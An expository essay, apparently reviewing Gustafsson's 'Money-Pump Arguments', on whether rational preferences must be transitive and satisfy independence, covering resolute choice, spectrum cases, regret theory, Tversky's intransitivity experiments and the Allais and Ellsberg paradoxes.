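Frederic Schick suggested in 1986 that the victim could see where the trades were leading and stop trading. This is good advice in the standard pump. But in the Upfront Money Pump, if Mr. S. refuses only the first offer, he ends up with the associate professorship (B), which he ranks below paying the $25. To keep A, he must also refuse B and then refuse C at node 3, even though he prefers C to A and no further offers follow.

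Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule, which he calls self-regulation, that gives Mr. S. a reason to refuse the first offer. Under this rule, an agent avoids, if it can, any option that may lead through permissible choices to a result it would not have picked from the full menu. Mr. S. would not pick A⁻ from a menu of A, A⁻, B and C, because A is the same job without the charge. He therefore refuses the first offer, which could lead to A⁻, and gets B. This avoids exploitation, but the proof above still implies that he chooses irrationally.

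*Money-Pump Arguments* also describes a pump that works against self-regulation. Mr. S. holds a ticket that gives him each of the three jobs with probability 1/3. He can swap it now for a ticket with the same odds but a small charge on every prize. If he refuses, the draw takes place, and the head then offers him the job he prefers to the one he has drawn, at double the charge: C if he drew A, A if he drew B, B if he drew C. He would accept any of these offers, so refusing the swap gives him an equal chance of the three jobs at double the charge, while accepting it gives him the same chances at the single charge. Self-regulation cannot rule out either choice, because he would have picked neither outcome from the full menu, where the free ticket is better than both. He therefore swaps and pays the single charge.

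### Keeping to a plan

In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen answers with resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it even where he would otherwise choose differently. Mr. S. plans to refuse every offer, so he turns down A⁻, B and C and keeps the job he came with.

*Money-Pump Arguments* examines node 3, where the plan requires Mr. S. to keep A although he prefers C. On one reading, he keeps A against his own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference is supposed to take account of everything Mr. S. cares about. Mr. S. might reply that following the plan gets him A, which is better than the A⁻ he would have had without it. But by node 3 he can no longer get A⁻, and the alternative to following the plan is C, which he prefers to A.

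Perhaps adopting the plan changes Mr. S.'s preferences, so that he no longer wants C. Then the head gets no money, but Mr. S. has had to give up his cyclic preferences to avoid losing it, as the argument says he should. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes him unable to accept later offers. It is hard to believe that an ordinary intention could do this. It would also give him the option of binding himself at node 1, which the original tree did not contain, and we can attach a cost to that option so that it is worse than paying the head. The same goes for the option of changing his preferences.

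Mr. S. might instead value steadfastness, so that at node 3 he prefers "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having broken it". If he cares about this, the descriptions of the outcomes should include it. Gustafsson doubts that a rational agent would care. Mr. S. made the plan to avoid paying the head, and at node 3 he is no longer at risk of paying. Having once decided on A does not by itself give him a reason to stick with it.

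An agent can also be modestly resolute, following its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help Mr. S., who prefers C at node 3, but it may help an agent whose preferences don't settle the choice.

Gustafsson's case against choosing contrary to preference depends on decision-tree separability, or something close to it, and McClennen rejects separability. Someone who thinks a past plan can give a person reasons will not find the case decisive. Piper, for one, argues in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014) that an agent who cannot remember the past and plan accordingly is not capable of rational choice. But she doesn't use this to defend circular preferences. On her reading, Schick and McClennen both offer ways to eliminate them.

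A resolute Mr. S. also has a problem that doesn't depend on separability, because he must first decide which plan to adopt. He prefers waiting for C to keeping A, taking B to waiting for C, and keeping A to taking B. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a rule that excludes an option only if the agent prefers some other option both to it and to everything the agent ranks below it. This excludes A⁻, because Mr. S. prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only option he ranks below A⁻, but it leaves A, B and C. With this rule and enough resolve he will never pay the head, but his preferences don't determine which of the three jobs to take.

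### Redescribing the outcomes

Mr. S. may object that paying $25 to keep a job he could have kept for free is humiliating. He prefers A⁻ to B, but prefers B to "A⁻, when I could have had A". If so, he refuses at node 1 and takes B at node 2.

Defenders of the axioms make similar moves. Davidson and colleagues argued that someone who prefers x to y and y to z, but later prefers z to x, does not have circular preferences, because x at the later time is a different option from x at the earlier time. Such moves are limited by the earlier rule that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

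Whether Mr. S. may redescribe A⁻ then depends on whether it is rational to mind being pumped. *Money-Pump Arguments* says it isn't. By the last offer in the standard pump, the chance to have A for free is already gone, and minding that gives weight to a sunk cost. This is less obvious in the Upfront Money Pump, because Mr. S. still has A at node 1. Gustafsson answers that Mr. S. knows he would take B at node 2, so he should already regard A as lost.

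Anyone who lets Maurice care about cowardice may find Gustafsson's restriction too strict, since disliking being made a fool of seems no stranger than disliking being a coward. Gustafsson grants that the restriction goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

 

Redescribing the outcomes can also make a money pump impossible. Suppose Maurice distinguishes "home, when the only alternative was Rome" from "home, when the only alternative was the mountains". Nobody can offer him a choice between the mountains and the first of these, because the mountains would then be an alternative. If his cycle of preferences includes that comparison, no exploiter can lead him around it. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice, but not about which alternatives he had. The outcome is then "home, without being a coward", and he could face a choice between that and the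 mountains.

### Endless offers

Some endless series of offers seem to trap even an agent who satisfies all four axioms. Suppose such an agent holds A and prefers more money to less. An exploiter offers it one dollar after another, without end. The agent can stop and keep its winnings at any point by refusing the next offer. But if it accepts every offer, it must return all the money and pay a further sum, which leaves it with A⁻. Each offer looks worth accepting, but accepting them all leaves the agent worse off than accepting none. If this shows that the agent's preferences are irrational, then money-pump arguments count against preferences that satisfy the axioms as well as preferences that violate them.

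*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that looking ahead protects the agent. If rationality required the agent to accept every offer, it would foresee at the first offer that it would end up with A⁻ rather than A, and it would refuse. So rationality cannot require the agent to accept them all. To show that rationality doesn't permit accepting them all either, Gustafsson adds a stronger principle, which says that an agent should not choose an option if some permissible way of continuing from it ends worse than every permissible result of an alternative.

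The agent still cannot avoid a dominated choice, since wherever it stops, it could have had another dollar by stopping one step later. Gustafsson therefore treats only exploitation, not the loss of a sure gain, as a sign of irrationality. He tentatively suggests that the agent should stop at the start and keep A, because any reason to continue either applies at every later step or requires stopping at an arbitrary point. This advice is odd, as the agent could earn a dollar by accepting one offer and refusing the next.

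We could instead apply the test only to finite trees. If the outcomes are certain and the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a finite tree contains a best outcome, and backward induction leads to one. The test would still apply to Mr. S., who loses his $25 in a tree with three nodes.

### Practical loss and inconsistency

Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think it unlikely that anyone will try to exploit it as the department head does, and Derek Parfit noted that circular preferences might also have good effects. These would be serious objections if the argument were a warning about losing money. Mr. S. could then weigh a remote risk of losing $25 against the trouble of revising his preferences, and might sensibly keep them.

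*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. It does not claim that circular preferences are costly in practice. Mr. S.'s rationality should not depend on whether he is lucky enough to avoid the head. The philosopher David Lewis took a similar view of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. In a passage that Levy quotes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Lewis remarks that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and says the fault is holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

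If the fault is inconsistency, perhaps we can show it without any trades. In 2013 Gustafsson proposed offering Mr. S. all three jobs at once, so that whichever he picks, he prefers another. Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not determine a choice among three. Mr. S. might prefer C to A when those are the only jobs on offer, yet be content to choose A when B is also available.

Piper even argues that a single choice cannot reveal circular preferences, because whatever Mr. S. picks is by definition what he most prefers. She attributes this view of preference to Davidson and colleagues' 1955 paper, but they thought it more plausible to treat preferences as lasting dispositions, for which particular choices are only evidence. On that view, Mr. S. can have all three preferences before he chooses anything.

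The Upfront Money Pump has an advantage here, because Mr. S. never has to choose among three jobs. At each node he either accepts an offer or goes on, so once he has predicted where going on would lead, he compares two outcomes. There is still dispute about why paying for A shows that his preferences are inconsistent, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz expressly leave that question aside.

Johanna Thoma argues that money-pump arguments can rely on two different standards of success. The first is that an agent should always pursue what it most prefers among the options still open, which would justify backward induction. The second is that the agent should do well by its preferences over everything that was open at the start, which would justify criticising the result. Her target is a stronger principle than Gustafsson's ban on paying for what one could keep, but the same question arises for Mr.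 S, who meets the first standard at every node and fails the second. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the two standards never conflict for an agent who maximises expected utility, so we can accept both. This shows that a rational agent could meet both standards, but not that it must. Someone who accepts only the first can agree that Mr. S pays $25 for nothing and still deny that he has made a mistake.

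## Must rational preferences be transitive?

Mr. S.'s strict preferences among jobs form a cycle, but an agent can also violate transitivity when some of its comparisons are ties. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates both kinds of violation with cups of coffee that contain one, two or three lumps of sugar. Suppose Nora cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three. She can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. If she picks the healthier cup whenever two cups taste the same, she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The Upfront Money Pump works on this cycle as it does on Mr. S.'s.

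Now suppose she stops worrying about her health and judges the cups by taste alone. Let A, B and C be the cups with one, two and three lumps. Then

C ≻ A, A ∼ B and B ∼ C.

This still violates transitivity, in the same way as her preferences about the sea's temperature. But the Upfront Money Pump requires a strict preference at every step, and Nora may refuse to swap a cup for one she likes equally well.

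### Breaking the ties with a small charge

Gustafsson's first way to extend the pump turns Nora's ties into strict preferences. She prefers three lumps to one, so she would pay a little for them. Let C⁻ be three lumps with a charge of two cents, and suppose C⁻ ≻ A. She was indifferent between B and C, so the charge should tip the balance and make B better than C⁻. B should still be better if it carries a charge of one cent, so B⁻ ≻ C⁻. And because A tied with B, A ≻ B⁻. Nora now has a strict cycle:

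A ≻ B⁻ ≻ C⁻ ≻ A.

The weak point is the inference from "B ties with C, and C is better than C⁻" to "B is better than C⁻". This is a case of transitivity, so someone who doubts the axiom may reject it. For example, a person could be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that if a small charge doesn't break a tie, the tie behaves like a preferential gap, and he has a separate money pump for gaps. The inference is more plausible for Nora's coffee, since she notices a difference of one cent even when she can't taste a difference of one lump.

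For violations with only one tie, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that improving one of two tied options does not make it worse than the other. Let C⁺ be C with a bonus too small to make it as good as B. An agent who holds A is offered A⁻, B, C⁺ and C in turn. If it reached the last offer, it might keep A or take C. C⁺ is better than C and, by the assumption, at least as good as A, so the agent would take C⁺ at the third offer. It prefers B to C⁺, so it would take B at the second. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it pays for A⁻ at the first. This pump fails against Nora, because her middle cup ties with both of the others and a bonus on it could make it better than both.

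### Three tickets and a wheel

Gustafsson's other argument needs no assumption about charges breaking ties. Suppose a wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and three tickets promise Nora these cups:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G₂ | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| G₃ | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

The argument uses the dominance principle that an agent should prefer one ticket to another if the first gives something at least as good on every colour and something better on a colour that might come up. G₁ and G₂ tie on red and on blue, but on green G₁ gives three lumps and G₂ gives one, so Nora should prefer G₁. Likewise, she should prefer G₂ to G₃ because of blue, and G₃ to G₁ because of red. She now has a cycle of strict preferences over the tickets, and the Upfront Money Pump works on it.

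The traveller who ranks Austin equal to both versions of Boston is not a counterexample to this principle, so Gustafsson does not assume what he wants to prove about transitivity. He grants that the principle may seem to assume part of what is disputed about independence.

If the three colours are equally likely, the argument hardly needs a money pump. Each ticket gives each cup with probability 1/3, so all three tickets are the same lottery, and dominance would require Nora to prefer that lottery to itself. Anyone who ranks tickets only by the probability of getting each cup must therefore give up either dominance or Nora's preferences.

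Mongin raises two objections. First, dominance applies only to colours that Nora thinks possible, and nobody can dictate her beliefs. If she is certain that red won't come up, she loses her reason for preferring G₃ to G₁. Mongin calls the remaining order well behaved. But G₃ and G₁ tie on the other two colours, so she now has G₁ ≻ G₂ ≻ G₃ ∼ G₁. These preferences still violate transitivity and leave her open to the four-offer pump. Besides, Gustafsson needs only a possible situation in which she thinks every colour could come up.

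Mongin's second objection is that preferences may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Mont Rose and Grand Paradis a year ahead. If the climber is very fit when the time comes, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is unfit, equally horrendous. Only if he is moderately fit will he have preferences like Nora's, with two ties and one strict preference. Tickets tied to his fitness then produce only one strict preference, and a cycle needs three. Tying the tickets to a coloured wheel instead doesn't help, because he remains uncertain about his fitness whichever colour comes up. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope.

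One answer is to include fitness in the description of the outcome, so that "Mont Blanc while moderately fit" is equally good on red and on blue. But the organiser must then be able to promise that outcome on any colour, which means controlling how fit the climber will be. The objection becomes a doubt about which tickets are possible.

Both of Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity rely on completeness as well, because transitivity also fails when an agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C but does not rank A against C. Without completeness, the arguments still rule out every cycle of weak preferences that includes at least one strict preference.

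### Long chains of small steps

Some of the best-known cases against transitivity involve longer chains. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a man about to buy the simplest model of a small car for $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems negligibly more, so he adds it. He then adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. When the price reaches $2,593, he finds he would rather have the simplest car, because the extras together are not worth $504 to him.

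The buyer may just have failed to add up, but the "spectrum" cases that the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin put forward in the 1990s are harder to dismiss. One such case starts with two years of torture. Slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long seems worse. Doubling the time again, for another slight drop in intensity, seems worse still. After twenty doublings, the pain is a faint ache that lasts about two million years. If "worse than" is transitive, the ache is worse than the torture, but Rachels and Temkin find it hard to believe that any length of mild ache could be. Temkin suggests that different considerations determine which pain is worse in different comparisons: duration for neighbours in the sequence, and intensity for the two ends.

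Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve replied in 2003 that the judgement about neighbouring pains does not by itself make preferences circular. Suppose torture has intensity 10, and the later pains have intensities of 9, 8.5, 8.25 and so on. Each pain could be slightly milder than the one before but worse because it lasts much longer, yet the intensity never falls below 8. A ranking can therefore be transitive even if every severe pain is followed by one that is slightly milder, longer and worse.

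To avoid this reply, the argument must reach the ache in a fixed number of steps. Someone who keeps transitivity then has to reject either one of the twenty steps or the comparison of the ends. One option is to reject the comparison, because it relies on intuitions about very large numbers. John Broome distrusts such intuitions, and nobody can really imagine two million years of anything. Another option is to reject one of the steps, though it may be impossible to say which, just as no single grain of sand seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap.

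Someone whose preferences follow all twenty-one judgements has a strict cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump works on cycles of any length. Rachels therefore cannot easily hold both that a rational person always prefers the better option and that "better than" forms a cycle. The money pump does not prove that "better than" is transitive, because it is an argument about preferences.

### The self-torturer

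In 1990, Warren Quinn described a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. Each week he may turn the dial up by one for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Every step looks worth taking, yet at 1,000 he would be in such agony that he would gladly give back the $10 million to return to 0.

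Quinn did not think the man had to revise these preferences. He advised the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This is a form of resolute choice, and it has the problem Mr. S. had at node 3. When the man reaches his stopping point, he prefers to take one more step.

If he looks ahead, his choice can depend, strangely, on whether the dial has one extra setting that he would never come near. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings, each with its money, if they are at most ten apart, and the lower one otherwise. Suppose also that stopping is final. By backward induction, he stops at 10 if the dial ends at 1,000, but he never turns the device on if it ends at 1,001.

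The steps may also be more harmful than they feel. If no step made the pain worse, setting 1,000 would hurt no more than setting 0. Gustafsson points out that options which seem identical side by side can compare differently with a third option. For example, one lump of sugar tastes different from three, while two lumps taste the same as three. Likewise, if 30 is the first setting the man can tell from 0, he can tell 29 from 30 indirectly, by comparing each with 0. And if avoiding the pain at 1,000 is worth more than $10 million to him, the average step does him more than $10,000 worth of harm.

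The man may answer that a step he cannot feel does him no harm, but then he has to explain how a thousand harmless steps led to agony. Quinn's supporters can reply that the pain belongs to the whole series and that we cannot divide it among the steps. If so, comparing neighbouring settings is a poor guide to which setting he should choose.

### Regret

Temkin's idea that different considerations are relevant to different comparisons has a counterpart in the economics of risk. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, published regret theory in 1982. In this theory, an option's value depends partly on what the agent would have got from the alternative.

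Suppose the wheel pays money and each colour has probability 1/3. Ticket X pays $10 on red, $20 on blue and $30 on green. Y pays $20, $30 and $10, and Z pays $30, $10 and $20. Missing out on $20 bothers Nora more than twice as much as missing out on $10. Y pays $10 more than X on red and on blue, but X pays $20 more on green, so she chooses X over Y. For the same reason, she chooses Y over Z and Z over X. All three tickets are the same lottery, so an agent who satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms would be indifferent between them.

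In a standard version of the theory, if X pays x₁, …, xₙ and Y pays y₁, …, yₙ in events with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then X ≿ Y exactly when

p₁Q(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)) ≥ 0.

The function Q gives large differences more than proportional weight. If Q were linear, regret theory would compare expected utilities. Tversky had already proved that a rule adding up differences along three or more dimensions is transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. The theorem covers regret theory if we treat events as dimensions, so with three or more events, any version that departs from expected utility violates transitivity for some options.

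Other rules based on comparison have the same problem. One is to choose the lottery that is more likely to pay more. Suppose three independent lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: the first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle, known as the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, and reported that people's choices between them can form a cycle.

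But regret need not violate transitivity. If regret is a real feeling that Nora can reasonably want to avoid, then "$10, having missed $30" is a different final outcome from "$10, having missed $20". X then leads to different outcomes depending on which ticket she turns down, so her preferences are not circular. If it is unreasonable for her to mind what she missed, the two outcomes count as the same under the rule that limits redescription, and her preferences are still circular.

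A defender of regret theory might say that her preferences between pairs don't apply when three tickets are available, so an exploiter can't use them in a series of offers. But only two options remain at the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump. For this defense to work at the earlier offers, she would have to regret missing a ticket that she knows she would have traded away.

### Tversky's experiment

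Tversky wanted to find out whether people's choices would run in circles under the right conditions. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

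The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when they compared a with e.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight violated transitivity, and he judged the violations statistically significant for five. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

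In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the promising participants, this time 15. About 31% of their triples of choices were intransitive, compared with the 20% expected if their underlying preferences were transitive. Because he screened participants in both experiments, the results show that he could elicit intransitive choices but provide little evidence of how common they are.

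### Changing tastes or real circles?

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. When they corrected it, only one of the eight students had a significant violation of transitivity.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober questioned the measure in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They imagine an academic who meets her student at the alumni centre, the business library or the coffee shop. Each time, she chooses between two of these places and picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Yet her preferences on any given day are transitive.

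If someone's preferences vary but are a strict transitive ranking at every moment, the choice frequencies must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The academic just satisfies this, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose x over y and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 70% of the time, would violate it with a total of 1.1, even though the majority choices are transitive. Tversky's student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, which gives 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, the student's violations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one of the eight students. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and three sets of gambles. One person showed significant violations, in two of the sets, which is no more than chance would produce. *Risky decision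 making* (2016) used a different model of error and a different kind of gamble, and also found very few people, if any, with truly intransitive preferences.

However, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) found evidence of intransitivity when they reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications in *Violations of transitive preference*. They compared how well different models explained each person's choices, whereas earlier researchers tested whether a transitive model could be rejected. A model that predicts intransitivity fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions. The two results are compatible, because 20 choices per pair may be too few to reject a transitive model even when an intransitive one fits better.

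*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preferences from noise. People tend to choose more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when errors are most likely, so circles caused by errors should usually include a slow choice. In two existing datasets, about 54% and 90% of the apparent circles contained only fast choices. The paper also develops a stricter test, which does not depend on any particular model of noise, and concludes that a substantial share of the violations is genuine. In the most common violation, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them in one large one, much like Tversky's car buyer.

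### What such findings can show about rationality

Regenwetter's example of the academic illustrates that changing one's mind does not violate transitivity, which concerns preferences held at the same time. If Alós-Ferrer and colleagues are right, some people do violate it, but they may be making a mistake. Tversky's participants seem to have considered violations mistakes. Most said that people's preferences are and should be transitive, and one who saw the record of his own choices said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule of ignoring small differences, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose.

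Tversky doubted that intransitive choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing options feature by feature and ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a good choice. This method fails when someone arranges the options to exploit it, as Tversky did. A person with limited time may therefore be rational to use a rule that sometimes produces intransitive choices.

Gustafsson's arguments concern the preferences, not the rule. They assume an agent who knows every offer in advance and can work out without effort where each one leads. The car buyer is not in that position while he judges the extras one at a time, so he may be right to skip the arithmetic. Once he knows that the extras total $504, the effort of adding them up is no longer an excuse. If he still thinks each extra is worth its price, and still prefers the plain car to the car with all of them, the money-pump argument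 applies to him.

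## Must rational preferences satisfy independence?

In 1953 Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that violate independence. He did not think they were mistakes, whereas most of Tversky's students thought intransitive choices were. Mongin (2017), in a history of the example, points out that Allais was arguing about what a rational person should choose. Decision theorists did not generally treat his example as an empirical refutation of independence until the late 1970s.

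### Allais's two choices

Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. The prizes are in dollars here, though Allais used francs.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L₂ | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| L₃ | $0 | $1M | $1M |
| L₄ | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Offered L₁ or L₂, many people take the certain million. Offered L₃ or L₄, many prefer a 10% chance of $5M to an 11% chance of $1M. No utility function fits both preferences:

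L₁ ≻ L₂ requires 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0).

L₄ ≻ L₃ requires 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M).

The first line subtracts 0.89u($1M) from both sides, and the second subtracts 0.89u($0). This holds for any u, so assuming that the fifth million is worth less than the first doesn't change the result.

Let A be $1M for certain, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5M, otherwise nothing. L₁ and L₃ give A with probability 0.11, while L₂ and L₄ give B with probability 0.11. With the remaining probability of 0.89, L₁ and L₂ give $1M, while L₃ and L₄ give nothing. Independence allows an agent to prefer either A or B, but an agent who prefers A must prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₃ to L₄, and an agent who prefers B must prefer L₂ to L₁ and L₄ to L₃. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, the strict form of the axiom does not apply, but together with the other axioms it requires indifference in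 both pairs.

People who make Allais's choices can reason much as Nora did about her holidays. Choosing L₂ would risk a fortune they could have for certain, but in the second pair a prize five times as large seems worth one more chance in a hundred of getting nothing.

### Ellsberg's urn

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. But they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls are black or yellow.

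The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the reverse. Yellow loses in the first two bets and wins in the last two, so the bets in each pair have different outcomes only if the ball is red or black. Since the probabilities are unknown, this is strictly a problem for Savage's theory, which has its own version of independence, not for von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

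### How common are Allais choices?

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". A manuscript version covers 83 experiments and 9,152 pairs of choices, and lists the results of each experiment. It counts both Allais's pattern (L₁ and L₄) and the reverse pattern (L₂ and L₃), which violates expected utility just as much.

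The frequencies of Allais's pattern and its reverse vary widely between experiments. In an experiment by Conlisk with hypothetical prizes in the millions, 44% of people showed Allais's pattern and 7% the reverse. Huck and Müller found 34% and 16% in a sample of the Dutch population when the prizes were hypothetical millions, but 19% and 7% when the top prize was real and worth about $28. Among students in the laboratory, with the same small real prizes, they found 7% and 1%. In one experiment by Baillon and colleagues, 3% of people showed Allais's pattern and 56% the reverse.

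Part of this is due to the probabilities used. Going from L₁ to L₂ moves ten tickets up to the top prize and only one down to nothing. Blavatskyy and colleagues report that the reverse pattern becomes more likely when experimenters split the moved probability evenly between the top prize and nothing. Across all the experiments, Allais's pattern was about three times as common as the reverse when prizes were hypothetical, but slightly less common when they were real. Small stakes may partly explain this difference, since few experimenters can pay out millions.

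The way the options are presented also matters. When Conlisk kept the prizes in the millions but described the lotteries as draws in several stages, the share of subjects showing Allais's pattern fell from 44% to 11%, and the share showing the reverse pattern rose to 17%. A staged description makes it easier to see that the two lotteries share a branch. Perhaps people then notice that this branch is irrelevant and correct a mistake. Or perhaps the description distracts them from their overall chance of ending up with nothing, which they reasonably care about. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, so we need to look at the reasons for ignoring the shared branch.

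### Why a shared branch should not matter

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma considers someone who must choose between cycling to work and taking the train without knowing whether it will rain. If the two are equally good in dry weather and the train is better in rain, the person should take the train.

Savage's sure-thing principle generalises this. If an agent weakly prefers one act to another given that an event happens, and also given that it doesn't, then it should weakly prefer that act when it doesn't know whether the event will happen. In Allais's example, the event is that one of tickets 1–89 comes up. If it happens, the choice within each pair makes no difference. If it doesn't, both pairs offer the same choice between $1M for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5M. It's hard to see why the prize on the undrawn tickets should affect which option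 is better.

Opponents of independence reply that a lottery as a whole can have features that none of its branches has. L₁, for example, is certain to make its owner a millionaire, and this certainty depends on all the tickets together. A defender of independence can answer that the owner will live through only one branch, and once she has her money in that branch, the certainty is of no further use to her. So the dispute is about whether the spread of possible results can matter to a rational agent in addition to the results themselves.

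If it can, perhaps it belongs in the description of the outcomes, as regret might. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that drawing ticket 100 after choosing L₂ leads to "$0 and considerable frustration", while the same ticket under L₄ brings less frustration, which removes the contradiction. But somebody might make Allais's choices on behalf of her children, in a draw held after her death that the children never hear about, so that nobody will be frustrated. For such cases, the textbook includes the risk itself in the outcome, which becomes "$0, having taken an avoidable risk".

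Redescribing the outcomes makes the preferences compatible with expected utility, but it conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which requires the agent to compare arbitrary lotteries over the outcomes. If one of the outcomes is "$1M, without having taken any risk", then a lottery that gives it with probability 0.5 is impossible, because anyone who gets it that way has taken a risk. An agent can hardly be required to rank impossible lotteries, and without those rankings the theorem doesn't apply. Thoma also points out that we can imagine an agent who has Allais's preferences but cares only about the money in each outcome, in which case the redescription would misrepresent what the agent cares about.

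### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

Thoma calls an agent with Allais's preferences Frieda, and supposes that she also prefers A, the certain million, to B, the 10/11 chance of $5M. So A ≻ B, but if C is getting nothing and p = 0.11, then

pB+(1-p)C ≻ pA+(1-p)C,

since this just restates her preference for L₄ over L₃. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump for any preferences of this shape. With Frieda's lotteries, it works as follows.

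1. Frieda holds L₄. An exploiter offers to replace it with a lottery that has the same odds but takes $1,000 off every result, including the result of winning nothing. If she accepts, there are no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she learns whether one of tickets 1–89 has come up. If so, she gets nothing and the problem is over.
3. If not, her L₄ has become B, and the exploiter offers her A for it.

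At step 3 she would take A, the certain million, so refusing at step 1 gives her L₃, an 11% chance of $1M. She prefers L₄ to L₃, and we assume that a charge of $1,000 doesn't change this, so she pays to avoid the later offer, which she knows she would accept. If she had refused both offers, she would have kept L₄ without paying and been $1,000 better off whichever ticket came up.

Someone who ranks B above A escapes this version of the pump but violates independence in the first pair instead. If she holds L₁, she knows that she would later swap her certain million for the gamble, so she pays to prevent the swap. These two cases don't cover someone who is indifferent between A and B, but *Money-Pump Arguments* gives another pump that works against Allais's preferences however the agent ranks A and B.

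Suppose that Frieda will get L₃ if a fair coin lands heads and L₂ if it lands tails. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to swap L₃ for L₄ if it landed heads, or L₂ for L₁ if it landed tails, for a $2,000 fee in either case. If her preferences are strong enough, she will accept either offer. Before the toss, she has a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing. A coin toss between L₄ and L₁ gives exactly the same chances, so the swaps leave her overall odds unchanged and cost her $2,000. When the exploiter offers, before the toss, to cancel both swaps for $1,000, she accepts, although she could have kept the original lottery for free by turning down every offer.

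This second argument assumes that, between two lotteries with the same odds, an agent prefers the one with the smaller charge. Even an extremely cautious person can accept this, since the smaller charge makes no bad result more likely. The argument also works against Ellsberg's preferences. Like the Upfront Money Pump, both pumps assume that an agent looks ahead and that each choice depends only on what the agent can still reach.

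### The form of independence that the theorem needs

The first money pump supports only the weaker form of independence, which forbids an agent who prefers A to B from preferring the mixture with B to the mixture with A. The agent may still be indifferent between the mixtures or have a preferential gap between them. The utility theorem requires the agent to strictly prefer the mixture with A.

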